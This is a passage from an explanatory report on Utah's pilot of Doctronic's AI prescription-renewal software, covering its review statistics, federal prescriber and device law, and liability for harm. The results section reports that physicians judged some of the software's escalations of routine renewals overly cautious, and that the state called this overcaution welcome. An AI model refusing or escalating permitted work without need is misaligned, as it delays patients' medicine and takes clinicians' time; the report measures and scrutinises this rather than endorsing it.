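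Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, including the cost of medicine. If deaths followed the same proportion, friction would account for 37,500 a year nationwide. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, and Nau expected pharmacies to keep contacting the usual doctor for most patients whose refills had run out.

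Several of the medicines that are riskiest to renew without tests are also risky to stop, so there is good reason to give a patient a short supply at once and make the next one depend on a test or an appointment. The AI office moved toward this by limiting the first supply of a blood thinner to 30 days. But it also wanted current laboratory results on file before release, and it did not explain what should happen to a patient who has two tablets left and no current results. A Doctronic physician could approve enough to cover the gap and order the test, but the memorandum does not require this.

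## What do the results published so far show?

Doctors who work for Doctronic have agreed with most of the renewals its software recommended, and the state has reported no serious safety incidents. This is reasonable evidence that the software isn't often badly wrong. It doesn't show how safe the software would be on its own, because a doctor checked each renewal first. There is almost no evidence yet on whether patients are better off.

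### What the percentages mean

In May, the state published figures for the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab tests. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a confirming test result, before approving the other 9%.

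A second physician then reviewed those disputed cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. Counting these second opinions, at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals, Fierce Healthcare reported. Physicians agreed with 69% of the software's escalations and thought the other 31% were overly cautious.

Out of every 100 requests, the figures work out roughly as follows:

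| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 66 |
| Software recommended renewal, first physician wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Software recommended renewal, neither physician approved | 2 |
| Software escalated, physician thought this was right | 19 |
| Software escalated, physician thought this was overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the software in about 85% of cases. The 91% and 97% figures cover only the renewals the software recommended.

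Agreement rates can be high simply because most requests are straightforward. If the physicians would have renewed the nine prescriptions on which they thought the software was too cautious, a program that approved every request would have agreed with them about 75% of the time. Doctronic's software did better than that, and it can clearly distinguish some difficult cases from easy ones.

The number of difficult cases the software caught is a more useful measure. The first physician saw a reason to hold back in 25 of the 100 requests. The software escalated 19 of these and recommended renewal in the other six. The second physician approved four of those six, and if that judgment was right, the software missed only two. The American College of Physicians wanted evaluators to measure whether the software overlooks important problems, and these numbers come closer to doing that.

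However, the second opinions skew the results in the software's favor, because the second physician apparently saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with it. The state attributes much of the gap between 91% and 97% to normal disagreement among doctors, but the first physician could also have been too lenient in approving some renewals. If a second physician had also rechecked the 66 approvals and questioned one in 20, about three more renewals would have been in dispute.

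The physicians also relied on what the software had gathered, so a renewal based on an incomplete history could still count as a success. Researchers made a similar point in JAMA Internal Medicine in August, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on Azra Bihorac's website. They wrote that public materials don't show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

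If the software escalates an easy case, the patient waits longer and a doctor spends time on it. A patient in a later phase could receive the wrong medicine if the software recommends a renewal it should have escalated. The AI office wrote in its data sheet that overcaution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it wasn't rushing to reduce it, TechTarget reported.

If Doctronic tunes the software to approve more requests, some of the nine overcautious escalations would become quick renewals, but some of the 19 requests that the software was right to escalate might also be approved. The May figures would then describe an older version of the software. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned in a JAMA Health Forum commentary that TechTarget cited that once an AI system is in use, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it received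 at the start.

### How many renewals has the software handled?

Fierce Healthcare described the five-month sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget gave the number of cases. Without that number, we can't tell how precise the percentages are. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 84% to 95%. With 500, the range would be about 88% to 93%.

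In October, KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Both figures are far below the tens of thousands of patients Doctronic had said could use the system in its first year.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the figures from May. If the software recommends renewal in 72% of cases, it should have completed far more than a quarter of the requests. The 72% most likely covers only people who finished the interview. Others may have asked for a medicine that wasn't on the list, failed the identity check, uploaded an unreadable photo or given up. If the 72% still held in September, about 1,500 requests must have ended before the software recommended a renewal or escalated the case. The software may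 also have been escalating more often since May, or the state and the journalists may have counted completed renewals differently.

The explanation matters to patients because their chance of getting a renewal from the software after starting a request may be much lower than 72%.

The low volume also slows the pilot's progress. Each class of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions to leave Phase One. If only renewals completed by the AI count, at most two classes could have reached that number by the end of September. At the same pace, all nine classes on the formulary would need almost three years to reach 250, even if patients' requests were spread evenly among them.

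### Who judged the software?

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews that produced the May figures. The company benefits when they approve a recommended renewal or call an escalation unnecessary, but they also have their own licenses to protect.

The state does not appear to have said whether these physicians saw the software's recommendation before deciding. In Phase One they probably did, since their job is to approve or reject it. Seeing it first could lead to the automation bias that Public Citizen and the American College of Physicians warned about. Doctronic could measure the effect by having some physicians decide cases without seeing the recommendation and comparing their approval rate with the others'.

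The AI office has begun an independent review of the results. According to Nonalgorithmic, it is using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor, and the review was still under way in mid-November. Using volunteers with no ties to Doctronic would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But if they see only the information the software collected, they will be no better able than the company's doctors to notice what it failed to ask.

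The October data also included 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns, in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic does not make clear whether these physicians were Doctronic's or the state's volunteers. If the 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals the AI completed, they made up more than 2% of those renewals. That is close to the 3% of recommended renewals that neither physician approved in the first five months, so the two figures may describe the same kind of case.

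Whether any of the 13 patients received the medicine depends on when the physicians objected. If they objected during the normal Phase One check, they presumably stopped the renewal, which would show that the check works. If they objected during the later independent review, a Doctronic physician had already approved the renewal and the patient probably took the medicine. That would show that the Phase One check misses problems.

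After about three months, Doctronic gave the state analyses of cases in which its software and its physicians had disagreed, rated on a published scale for medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that none of these cases rated higher than "minor-to-moderate risk." The company supplied those ratings, and they predate most of the requests in the October data. The severity of the 13 flagged renewals is unknown.

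### What can "no serious incidents" prove?

In the same update, the AI office said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic has since said that its results show no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic. But a few hundred cases are too few to rule out a rare, severe harm.

If an event hasn't occurred in a set of cases, statisticians can estimate its highest plausible rate by dividing three by the number of cases. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives 1.2% for 250 cases at the usual 95% confidence level.

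To see why this works, suppose that 1.2% of renewals led to a serious incident. Each renewal would then have a 98.8% chance of avoiding one, and the chance of 250 in a row doing so would be 0.988 to the power of 250, or about 5%. At a higher incident rate, a perfect record would be even less likely.

| Renewals without a serious incident | Highest plausible rate | Incidents that rate would cause in 20,000 renewals |
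|---|---|---|
| 250 (Phase One in the signed contract) | 1.2% | 240 |
| 600 (slightly more than the AI completed by September) | 0.5% | 100 |
| 1,250 (Phases One and Two in the signed contract) | 0.24% | 48 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The true rate could be far below these limits, or even zero. But 1,250 cases would be too few to show that serious incidents happen less than once in 1,000 renewals. Utah would need about 3,000 cases without an incident for that.

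Even these limits are optimistic, because the rule assumes the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If 100 patients account for 250 renewals, the state learns less than it would from 250 different patients, because someone whose kidneys are healthy enough for one medicine is more likely to be safe on the next.

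The patients also chose to use an online service and had to pass its identity and prescription checks. People who find such checks difficult, perhaps because of poor eyesight or memory, are probably underrepresented, which could make the results better than they would be for the whole population. But the service may also attract people who have no regular doctor and haven't had a blood test for years, who would be riskier than average. The state had planned to collect data on particular groups of patients later in the pilot.

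The rule also depends on someone noticing an incident and reporting it. Suppose a man renews his blood thinner through Doctronic and is taken to an emergency room two months later with internal bleeding. The staff would treat the bleeding and record the medicine, but they might have no reason to ask how he last renewed it. Unless he or his family connected the bleeding to the renewal and contacted Doctronic or the state, the pilot's safety record would not include the incident.

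Some harms would take longer to appear than the pilot has been running. The AI office gave its update at three months, when a patient who had received a 90-day supply on the first day would only just have finished it. Too much thyroid hormone can weaken bones over years, and few patients would trace a fracture to an old renewal. The contract provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes only in Phase Three. Until then, the company could learn more by asking every patient, after a fixed period, about side effects, hospital visits and changes in treatment.

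The absence of reported incidents partly reflects the work of the doctors who approved each renewal. To estimate how the software would do by itself, the state should count the renewals that would have caused harm if nobody had stopped them. The 13 flagged cases are a starting point. For each one, the state could publish the medicine involved, what the software missed and what might have happened to the patient.

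The state has also received the results of an outside security test, which found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that existing safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and block the unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances.

### The study of 500 urgent-care visits

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a paper that company scientists released in July 2025. They used the records of 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits to compare the software's conclusions with those of the treating clinicians. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was compatible with the clinician's in 99.2%. A language model scored the matches with the source of each answer hidden, and human experts also reviewed cases.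 When the diagnoses differed, the experts preferred the software's answer in about 36% of cases and the clinician's in about 9%, and considered the rest equally good.

Treatment plans can agree more often than diagnoses because different minor illnesses often need the same care. If a clinician diagnoses a cold and the software diagnoses viral bronchitis, both may advise rest, fluids and a visit to a doctor if the cough gets worse.

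The study influenced the pilot. It convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions reliably, and it impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. When the pilot was announced, Deseret News (2026) listed the 99% figure among the key points of its article on AI renewals, where readers could easily have mistaken it for the software's accuracy at renewing prescriptions.

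But the software did a different job in the study. An urgent-care clinician has to work out what is causing a new problem, such as a sore throat, and usually recommends a short treatment. For a renewal, the diagnosis is already known, and the hard part is finding out whether anything has changed since a doctor chose the medicine and dose. The patient may feel well even if something has. A system that is excellent at recognizing sinus infections could still fail to ask when someone on a diuretic last had a potassium test.

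The researchers also used records of past visits, so no patient was treated on the software's advice and the study couldn't show whether such patients would recover or come to harm. The study does support the narrower claim that the software can interpret symptoms about as well as a telehealth clinician. That ability is relevant to renewals when a patient reports a new symptom, but not when a problem has no symptoms yet.

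Perrone reported in July that this paper was still the only publication about Doctronic's technology and that the company planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still relied on figures Doctronic had reported to the state and cited no company study of renewals.

### Should the data have come first?

Bressman, who thinks Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch, told Perrone that state officials were mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith."

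Phase One protected patients while the state collected this data, but Doctronic did not need a waiver to find out whether its software agreed with doctors about renewals. The Utah physicians in its existing telehealth practice could have handled renewal requests as usual while the software made its own recommendations in the background, and the company could have compared the two. As it did with the urgent-care visits, it could also have tested the software on old renewal requests, including some that doctors had refused.

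Such a study would have had its own limits, because patients may answer a chatbot differently than they would a doctor, and old records wouldn't show what the software would have asked. So a live pilot would still have been needed eventually. Bressman's objection is still persuasive, because a background study could have found the most common mistakes at little risk, and the state would have had figures to show the medical board in January instead of May.

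The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now describes a more demanding route to approval. Outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience, including members of relevant agencies and boards, examine each proposal. The applicant must also provide a demonstration version that the office can test and a list of the cases it used to look for failures in any generative AI. It is unclear whether Doctronic went through all of these steps. They would catch some dangerous products early, but a demonstration and a list of test cases do not show how a product performs on a large set of realistic renewals.

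### Is there evidence that patients benefit?

When the pilot launched, the state planned to track refill times, whether patients took their medicine as prescribed, patient satisfaction, costs, safety and the effect on clinics' work, according to Government Technology. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of these measurements for later phases.

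The office did have anecdotal feedback. People told it they might benefit from support in several languages, immediate answers and 24-hour service. Some described a more thorough collection of medical history. Some pharmacists found the service convenient when a patient needed a new authorization. Pavelle later told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts." He said this was especially useful for older people with several conditions, because the software checks for drug interactions at every renewal.

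Repeat use is a good sign that some patients find the service easy, but it doesn't show that they are healthier or that they would otherwise have gone without medicine. The service adds a little convenience for a patient whose own doctor would have renewed the prescription the same afternoon, and helps much more if the patient would have spent three weeks without blood pressure tablets. The published figures don't distinguish between these cases.

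Doctronic may already have much of the data needed to do so. Surescripts records when patients collect their medicines, so Doctronic could count the days each user went without a supply before and after joining the pilot. It would also need a comparison group, such as similar patients who renewed through a clinic or a pharmacist. People tend to look for a new service just after something has gone wrong with the old one, so many would have had fewer gaps the following year anyway.

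The same comparison could address safety. The state argues for a looser rule on health records partly because it believes clinics often renew prescriptions without much individual review. If that is right, ordinary renewals should also contain mistakes that a careful physician would catch. The volunteer reviewers could check a sample of renewals from Utah clinics alongside Doctronic's, without knowing which were which. A 2% rate of flagged renewals would be better than the clinics' rate if theirs was 5%, but much worse if theirs was 0.1%.

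If the state waits until the later phases to measure benefits, it may have to decide whether to continue the pilot before it knows how much it helps patients.

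## Does federal law allow AI to prescribe?

Federal law probably allows Phase One of the pilot, because a licensed physician approves every renewal. The legal case for the later phases, in which the software would act first, is much weaker. Neither the FDA nor any court appears to have ruled on the question.

Utah cannot settle by contract whether federal law allows AI to prescribe. A state can set aside its own rules, but federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and DOPL's promise not to enforce licensing rules binds only DOPL. Doctronic has to satisfy two parts of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, one that restricts who may prescribe and another that regulates medical devices, which can include software.

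### Who counts as a prescriber?

The U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* requires a prescription for drugs that are safe only under the supervision of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug," and for drugs whose FDA approval requires that supervision. A pharmacy may dispense them only on the practitioner's written prescription, on an oral prescription that the pharmacist promptly writes down, or as a refill that the prescriber has authorized. Most of Doctronic's formulary falls under this rule, though products sold without a prescription, such as melatonin, do not.

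The provision on refills doesn't apply to Doctronic's renewals, even though nearly everyone calls them refills. It covers only refills a prescriber has already authorized, and Ruth has used all of hers.

The best argument for the pilot is that the section does not define "licensed by law," and in practice the states decide who gets a license. When Utah allowed nurse practitioners to prescribe, pharmacies could fill their prescriptions without any change in federal law. A state that authorized software to prescribe might likewise make it a practitioner, and Utah's agreement expressly permits Doctronic's AI to tell a pharmacist to renew a prescription.

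But nurse practitioners have licenses, and Doctronic's software has only a waiver of the requirement to hold one. The prescription rule, which Congress wrote in 1951, mentions only a license. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 is broader and defines a practitioner as someone "licensed, registered, or otherwise permitted" to handle controlled drugs. A waiver might count as permission under that definition, if software could count as a person. A court might not read much into the difference in wording, because the prescription rule was written first. It would still have to decide whether "practitioner," which ordinarily means a person, can include a computer program.

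If the software is not a practitioner, the pharmacy could be the first to break the law. A drug dispensed without a valid prescription counts as misbranded, and misbranding can be a crime even if nobody intended it. Anyone who causes the violation, possibly including Doctronic, can also be liable. But only the federal government can enforce this part of the Act. Neither patients nor the Utah medical board could sue under it, so the practical risk depends on what the FDA and the Justice Department choose to do.

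### Would a named physician be enough?

In Phase One, a physician reads each case and approves the renewal, so the prescription is the physician's even if software prepared it, much as clinic staff often prepare renewals for a doctor to sign. A hasty review might be poor medicine, but the order would still come from a licensed practitioner.

In the later phases, the renewal would carry the name of a physician who had not yet seen the case and might never see it. Doctronic could compare this to a standing order, under which a doctor sets criteria in advance and a licensed person, such as a nurse or pharmacist, normally applies them to patients the doctor never meets, as with flu vaccines. In Utah's pilot, software would apply the criteria, and the agreement does not require the named physician to write or approve them. The physician also loses the agreement's protection if they have direct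 contact with the patient.

In the 2000s, federal prosecutors won convictions against internet pharmacies whose doctors approved orders based on online questionnaires, and some judges reasoned that a valid prescription requires a real examination or consultation. Many of those cases involved mass sales of addictive drugs, so they are a poor comparison for a lisinopril renewal, but they suggest that a doctor's signature alone may not make a prescription valid.

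Doctronic could strengthen its position by having the named physician approve the criteria for each drug, monitor the results and stop doubtful renewals. The prescription would then look more like the physician's own decision. But the software would also look more like the physician's tool, which raises the question of whether it is a medical device.

### Is the software a medical device?

The Act's definition of a device includes products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA has long applied it to software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. As Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explained in slides for the FDA, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

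1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

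The FDA explains how it currently reads these conditions in guidance it reissued on January 29, 2026, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency would probably approach Doctronic.

| Condition | Phase One | Phase Three |
|---|---|---|
| No medical images or signals | Probably met | Probably met |
| Uses medical information | Met | Met |
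| Advises a health professional | Partly met: a physician gets the recommendation, but it is for one specific treatment | Not met: the pharmacy gets an order |
| Professional can review the basis | Depends on what the physician sees | Not met: no physician reviews the case beforehand |

The first condition depends on what counts as a medical image. The FDA counts a picture as one if software analyzes it for a medical purpose, even if someone took it for another reason. Read literally, this could include Ruth's photo of her pill bottle. But the agency's examples are scans, skin images and tissue samples, and reading a drug's name off a label has little in common with analyzing those.

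The third condition is harder for Doctronic, even in Phase One. In the FDA's view, software fails it by giving a specific treatment directive, and "renew lisinopril, 10 milligrams, for 90 days" is very specific. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that the 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, but that the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests a particular antibiotic for a professional to consider, which is fairly close to suggesting a renewal for a physician to approve.

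This would give Doctronic a federal promise not to enforce the rules, like the one it already has from DOPL. The promise might not cover every renewal, since a patient whose blood pressure is still high could reasonably stay on the same dose, take a higher one or change drugs.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by telling the professional how they built and tested the software, how well it performed in clinical studies, and what information about the patient is missing. A physician reviewing an apixaban renewal, for example, would need to know that the software had no recent kidney test. Neither Doctronic nor the state appears to have published what the reviewing physicians see. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions (automation bias). A renewal is rarely an emergency, so the physician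 should have time to check.

Even then, the exemption depends on what the software is intended to do. Utah and Doctronic announced from the start that the software would eventually act alone, so the FDA could treat Phase One as a trial of an autonomous product. The software also deals directly with patients, and the FDA says software that makes recommendations to patients rather than professionals is a device.

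The exemption would almost certainly not apply by Phase Three. A pharmacist is a health professional, but would receive a finished order rather than a recommendation about treatment. A doctor would check a sample of cases, but too late to use the software's advice in making the original decisions. Phase Two has the same problem, because the doctor would review every case but only afterwards.

Software that loses the exemption must still fit the general definition to count as a device. That definition covers software intended for treatment, and continuing a blood pressure drug is plainly treatment. Congress also exempted software for the administrative support of health care facilities, which might appeal to Doctronic, since it calls renewals largely administrative. But that exemption suits billing and scheduling software much better than a program that asks about side effects and decides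 whether a patient should stay on a medicine.

### Doctronic's position and its critics

Doctronic's executives argue that their AI practices medicine, which the states regulate. They would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said. The company may still have approached the agency, because companies often keep early talks with the FDA confidential.

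State Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored Utah's sandbox law, expressed a similar idea in the Utah Department of Commerce announcement, saying the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device." But he explained the principle as automation supporting humans rather than replacing them, which describes Phase One better than Phase Three.

Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, saw some merit in both readings. He told IT Brief UK that the system could fall under state authority because it functions as a practitioner by renewing prescriptions. But he added that the FDA has said it can treat AI as a device when it is used to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. He also said the agency might hold off on intervening.

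Doctronic's position has a practical basis, because the FDA does not normally supervise how doctors practice. Congress has also barred the agency from interfering when practitioners use legally marketed devices to treat their patients. But that protects practitioners who use a device and does not make the device itself a practitioner. If Doctronic insists its software is a practitioner, it has to explain why the software needs no license. If the named physician is the real practitioner, the software is a tool, and from Phase Two onward it would not qualify for the exemption covering tools that advise professionals.

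When the pilot launched, Public Citizen pointed out in *Utah Pilot Program for Medication Renewals with AI Perverts Medical Practice* that the FDA was not regulating it. In its May letter to Boyd, copied to the FDA, the group urged medical boards to coordinate with federal regulators. It cited Mello's commentary and a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Sara Gerke and colleagues for the view that autonomous prescribing systems are probably devices, particularly when they carry out treatment instead of supporting a clinician's judgment.

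For Phase Three, this fits the law better than Doctronic's argument does, though the limits of the FDA's power are not entirely clear. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and worry about confusion between regulators.

### What has the FDA said and done?

The FDA released the first version of its 2026 guidance on January 6, the same day Utah announced the pilot. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation," but *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concluded that it kept many existing policies and that the agency had not made a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

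In July, an FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. The published statement did not address whether Doctronic needed authorization. Perrone called the agency's approach hands-off.

The FDA came closer to addressing the question on August 18, when it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It proposed judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. One of its examples, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), is software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat. The FDA rated this less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own. By these criteria, Doctronic's software in Phase Three would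 be fully autonomous, and the possible harm would range from slight for a vitamin to severe for a blood thinner.

The strep example is the clearest public sign that the FDA thinks device rules can reach software that prescribes. But the FDA states on its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not guidance, makes no policy changes and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices.

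The FDA is considering an approach modeled on how doctors qualify. A developer would first test the finished product on skills such as recognizing emergencies, staying within its intended role and adjusting doses for kidney function. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, possibly through "shadow deployment," a background test of the kind Doctronic could have run on renewals before the pilot.

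But the agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which is nearer to Utah's approach. Lenz (2026) observed in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA had already described a similar trade-off in earlier guidance but had been reluctant to make it.

In September, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics had reported an apparent exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics described it as a language model that talks with patients under a clinician's supervision, with a fixed protocol running underneath. The department may not count it as generative AI because the model does not make the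 medical decisions. Doctronic could perhaps seek clearance for a similar design, but it would have to give up some of the independence it wants.

The FDA also has its own experiment, TEMPO, which lets some digital health products reach patients without prior authorization while their makers collect real-world data. MedTech Dive reported that TEMPO includes generative AI products, such as a voice agent that gives cognitive behavioral therapy by phone. So the agency has at least one way to supervise a trial like Utah's without first requiring full authorization.

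Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comment period on the discussion paper closed on October 19 after hundreds of responses, and that the FDA was still planning its policy in early November. The policy could take a long time. Covington noted that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. On that schedule, Doctronic could reach Phase Three before the FDA's rules are in place.

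By early December, the FDA did not appear to have authorized Doctronic's software, ordered the company to stop or declared the software exempt. The Trump administration's support for AI makes enforcement less likely. In December 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to look for state AI rules that hold the technology back, and Sheppard Mullin thought Utah's pilot could be seen as consistent with that aim. But an executive order cannot change the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA could still act later.

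### The Healthy Technology Act

One bill in Congress would address the prescriber question directly. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would add AI and machine learning technology to the meaning of "practitioner licensed by law" in the prescription rule. According to the text in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), the technology would have to meet two conditions:

- It must be "authorized pursuant to a statute of the State involved to prescribe the drug involved."
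- The FDA must have approved, cleared or authorized it under one of four sections of the Act, which cover the main routes to market for devices and emergency use.

Doctronic might already meet the first condition. Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic under a 2024 statute, and the formulary lists the drugs. A skeptic could argue that the statute never mentions prescribing and that the bill's drafters did not intend a temporary waiver to qualify. The second condition is a clearer obstacle, because the FDA does not appear to have authorized the software.

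The bill would therefore make it easier for AI to prescribe but would not by itself legalize Doctronic's later phases. An AI prescriber would need permission from both the state and the FDA, which weakens the idea that software can't be both a practitioner and a device. The bill does not require a physician to supervise the AI, so the states and the FDA would presumably decide whether to require it.

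According to its official title, the bill would "clarify" that AI can qualify to prescribe, which suggests that its supporters consider current law uncertain. The bill's existence doesn't prove that AI prescribing is illegal now, and courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed.

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced H.R. 238 on January 7, 2025, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. It was still there in late July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). A 2023 bill with the same approach did not become law. Unless Congress passes the current bill before its session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

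No other federal bill appears to directly address whether AI can be a prescriber. Critics could instead use a citizen petition to formally ask the FDA to declare Doctronic's software a device, but they do not appear to have done so. Public Citizen copied the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission and Utah's members of Congress on its May letter, but unlike a petition, a copied letter does not require the FDA to respond.

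## Who is answerable if a renewal harms a patient?

In Phase One, an injured patient's clearest claim is against the doctor who approved the renewal. In Phase Three, a doctor may not have seen the case, so the patient would have to rely on claims against the company and the physician named on the prescription. Courts have barely begun to decide how such claims work. The state's waiver preserves the patient's right to sue but does not settle who should pay.

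### A missed ulcer in Phase One

Frank, another invented patient, is 72 and takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. Three weeks ago a clinic found a stomach ulcer, which can bleed badly in someone on this drug. When his prescription runs out, he tells Doctronic's software that he has had some stomach trouble. The software doesn't ask what he means and recommends a 90-day renewal. A Doctronic physician approves it, a pharmacist dispenses the drug, and ten days later Frank is in the hospital with heavy bleeding.

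To win a malpractice case, Frank would have to show that a clinician owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused his injury. The **reviewing physician** decided whether he got the tablets, so that duty should be easy to establish. A careful doctor who read about stomach trouble in a patient on apixaban would probably have asked about it.

Frank's case would be weaker if he had never mentioned his stomach. He would then have to argue that the physician should have asked more questions or looked for his records. His lawyer could cite the screening questions that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed for blood thinners in May as evidence of what reasonable care involves. But the questions cover signs of bleeding, not ulcers. If Frank's ulcer hadn't bled yet, he might have answered no to all of them, unless he thought to report the endoscopy that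 found it as a recent procedure.

Causation could be the hardest thing for Frank to prove. Stopping apixaban raises the risk of a stroke, so a good doctor might have kept him on it while treating the ulcer. Frank would need to persuade a jury that a proper review would probably have prevented the bleeding, perhaps because the doctor would have paused the drug for a few days.

Frank could also sue the **company** for designing software that failed to escalate his case. Doctronic would probably reply that a doctor made the final decision. That might reduce its share of the fault but not remove it, because Utah juries divide fault among everyone responsible and each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose Frank's losses came to $400,000, and the jury assigned 60% of the fault to the physician, 25% to Doctronic and 15% to Frank for being vague. The physician would owe him $240,000 and the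 company $100,000. If Frank's share reached 50%, he would get nothing.

A claim against the **pharmacist** would be harder. In 2003, the Utah Supreme Court held that pharmacists generally have no duty to warn patients about a prescription drug's risks, because that is the prescribing doctor's job. Pharmacists can still be liable for other kinds of carelessness. If Frank had collected his ulcer treatment from the same pharmacy, he could argue that the pharmacist should have noticed the conflict and sent the renewal back to a Doctronic doctor.

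Frank would probably get nothing from the **state**. Utah's agencies are generally immune from claims that they were negligent in granting a license, approval or similar authorization. Under the contract posted by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic has also agreed to hold the AI office, DOPL and their staff harmless from claims arising from its work. That clause protects the agencies rather than patients, and it is worth only as much as Doctronic can pay. The state could have asked Doctronic to promise compensation for injured users as well, since the 2024 law listed restitution to users among the terms such an agreement could include, but the signed contract contains no such promise.

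### The same mistake in Phase Three

In Phase Three, doctors would check only a sample of renewals afterwards. They most likely wouldn't read Frank's case, and a review after ten days would come too late to prevent the bleeding.

The **named prescriber** would then be the only doctor connected to the renewal. DOPL's waiver protects this doctor from professional discipline but not from a lawsuit. Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, as of late November, Frank has a physician-patient relationship with the named doctor, and each renewal counts as that doctor's practice of medicine, whether or not the doctor reviews it. This should make it easier for Frank to show that the doctor owed him a duty of care.

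Frank would find it harder to show what the doctor did wrong, since the doctor made no decision about him. He would probably have to challenge the protocol, the set of rules under which the software authorizes renewals in the doctor's name. If the protocol allowed apixaban to be renewed without a question about ulcers, he could argue that a careful doctor would never have accepted it. The doctor might answer that Doctronic controlled the software. Courts have long dealt with doctors who supervise nurses and physician assistants, but they have no settled standard for supervising a program that may handle thousands of patients.

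A patient could sue the named physician over a renewal the physician never saw, so the physician has good reason to look into doubtful cases. But a doctor who phoned Frank about his stomach would lose the waiver's protection from discipline, even though the call would make a lawsuit less likely.

The **company** would be more exposed to liability than in Phase One, because it could no longer point to a doctor who had considered Frank's case. The **pharmacist** might be too, because the 2003 ruling assumed that a doctor stood between the drug and the patient. If no doctor had looked at the renewal, a court might expect more of the pharmacist.

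Frank's claim against the state would be no stronger than before, even though state officials would have allowed the software to act alone. The immunity law protects that kind of decision.

### Malpractice or a defective product?

Frank could try both a malpractice claim and a product liability claim, because Doctronic's software does a clinician's job but is also something a company designed and sold. Malpractice depends on whether a clinician met the standard of care, while product liability depends on whether a product was defective, for example because a safer design was available.

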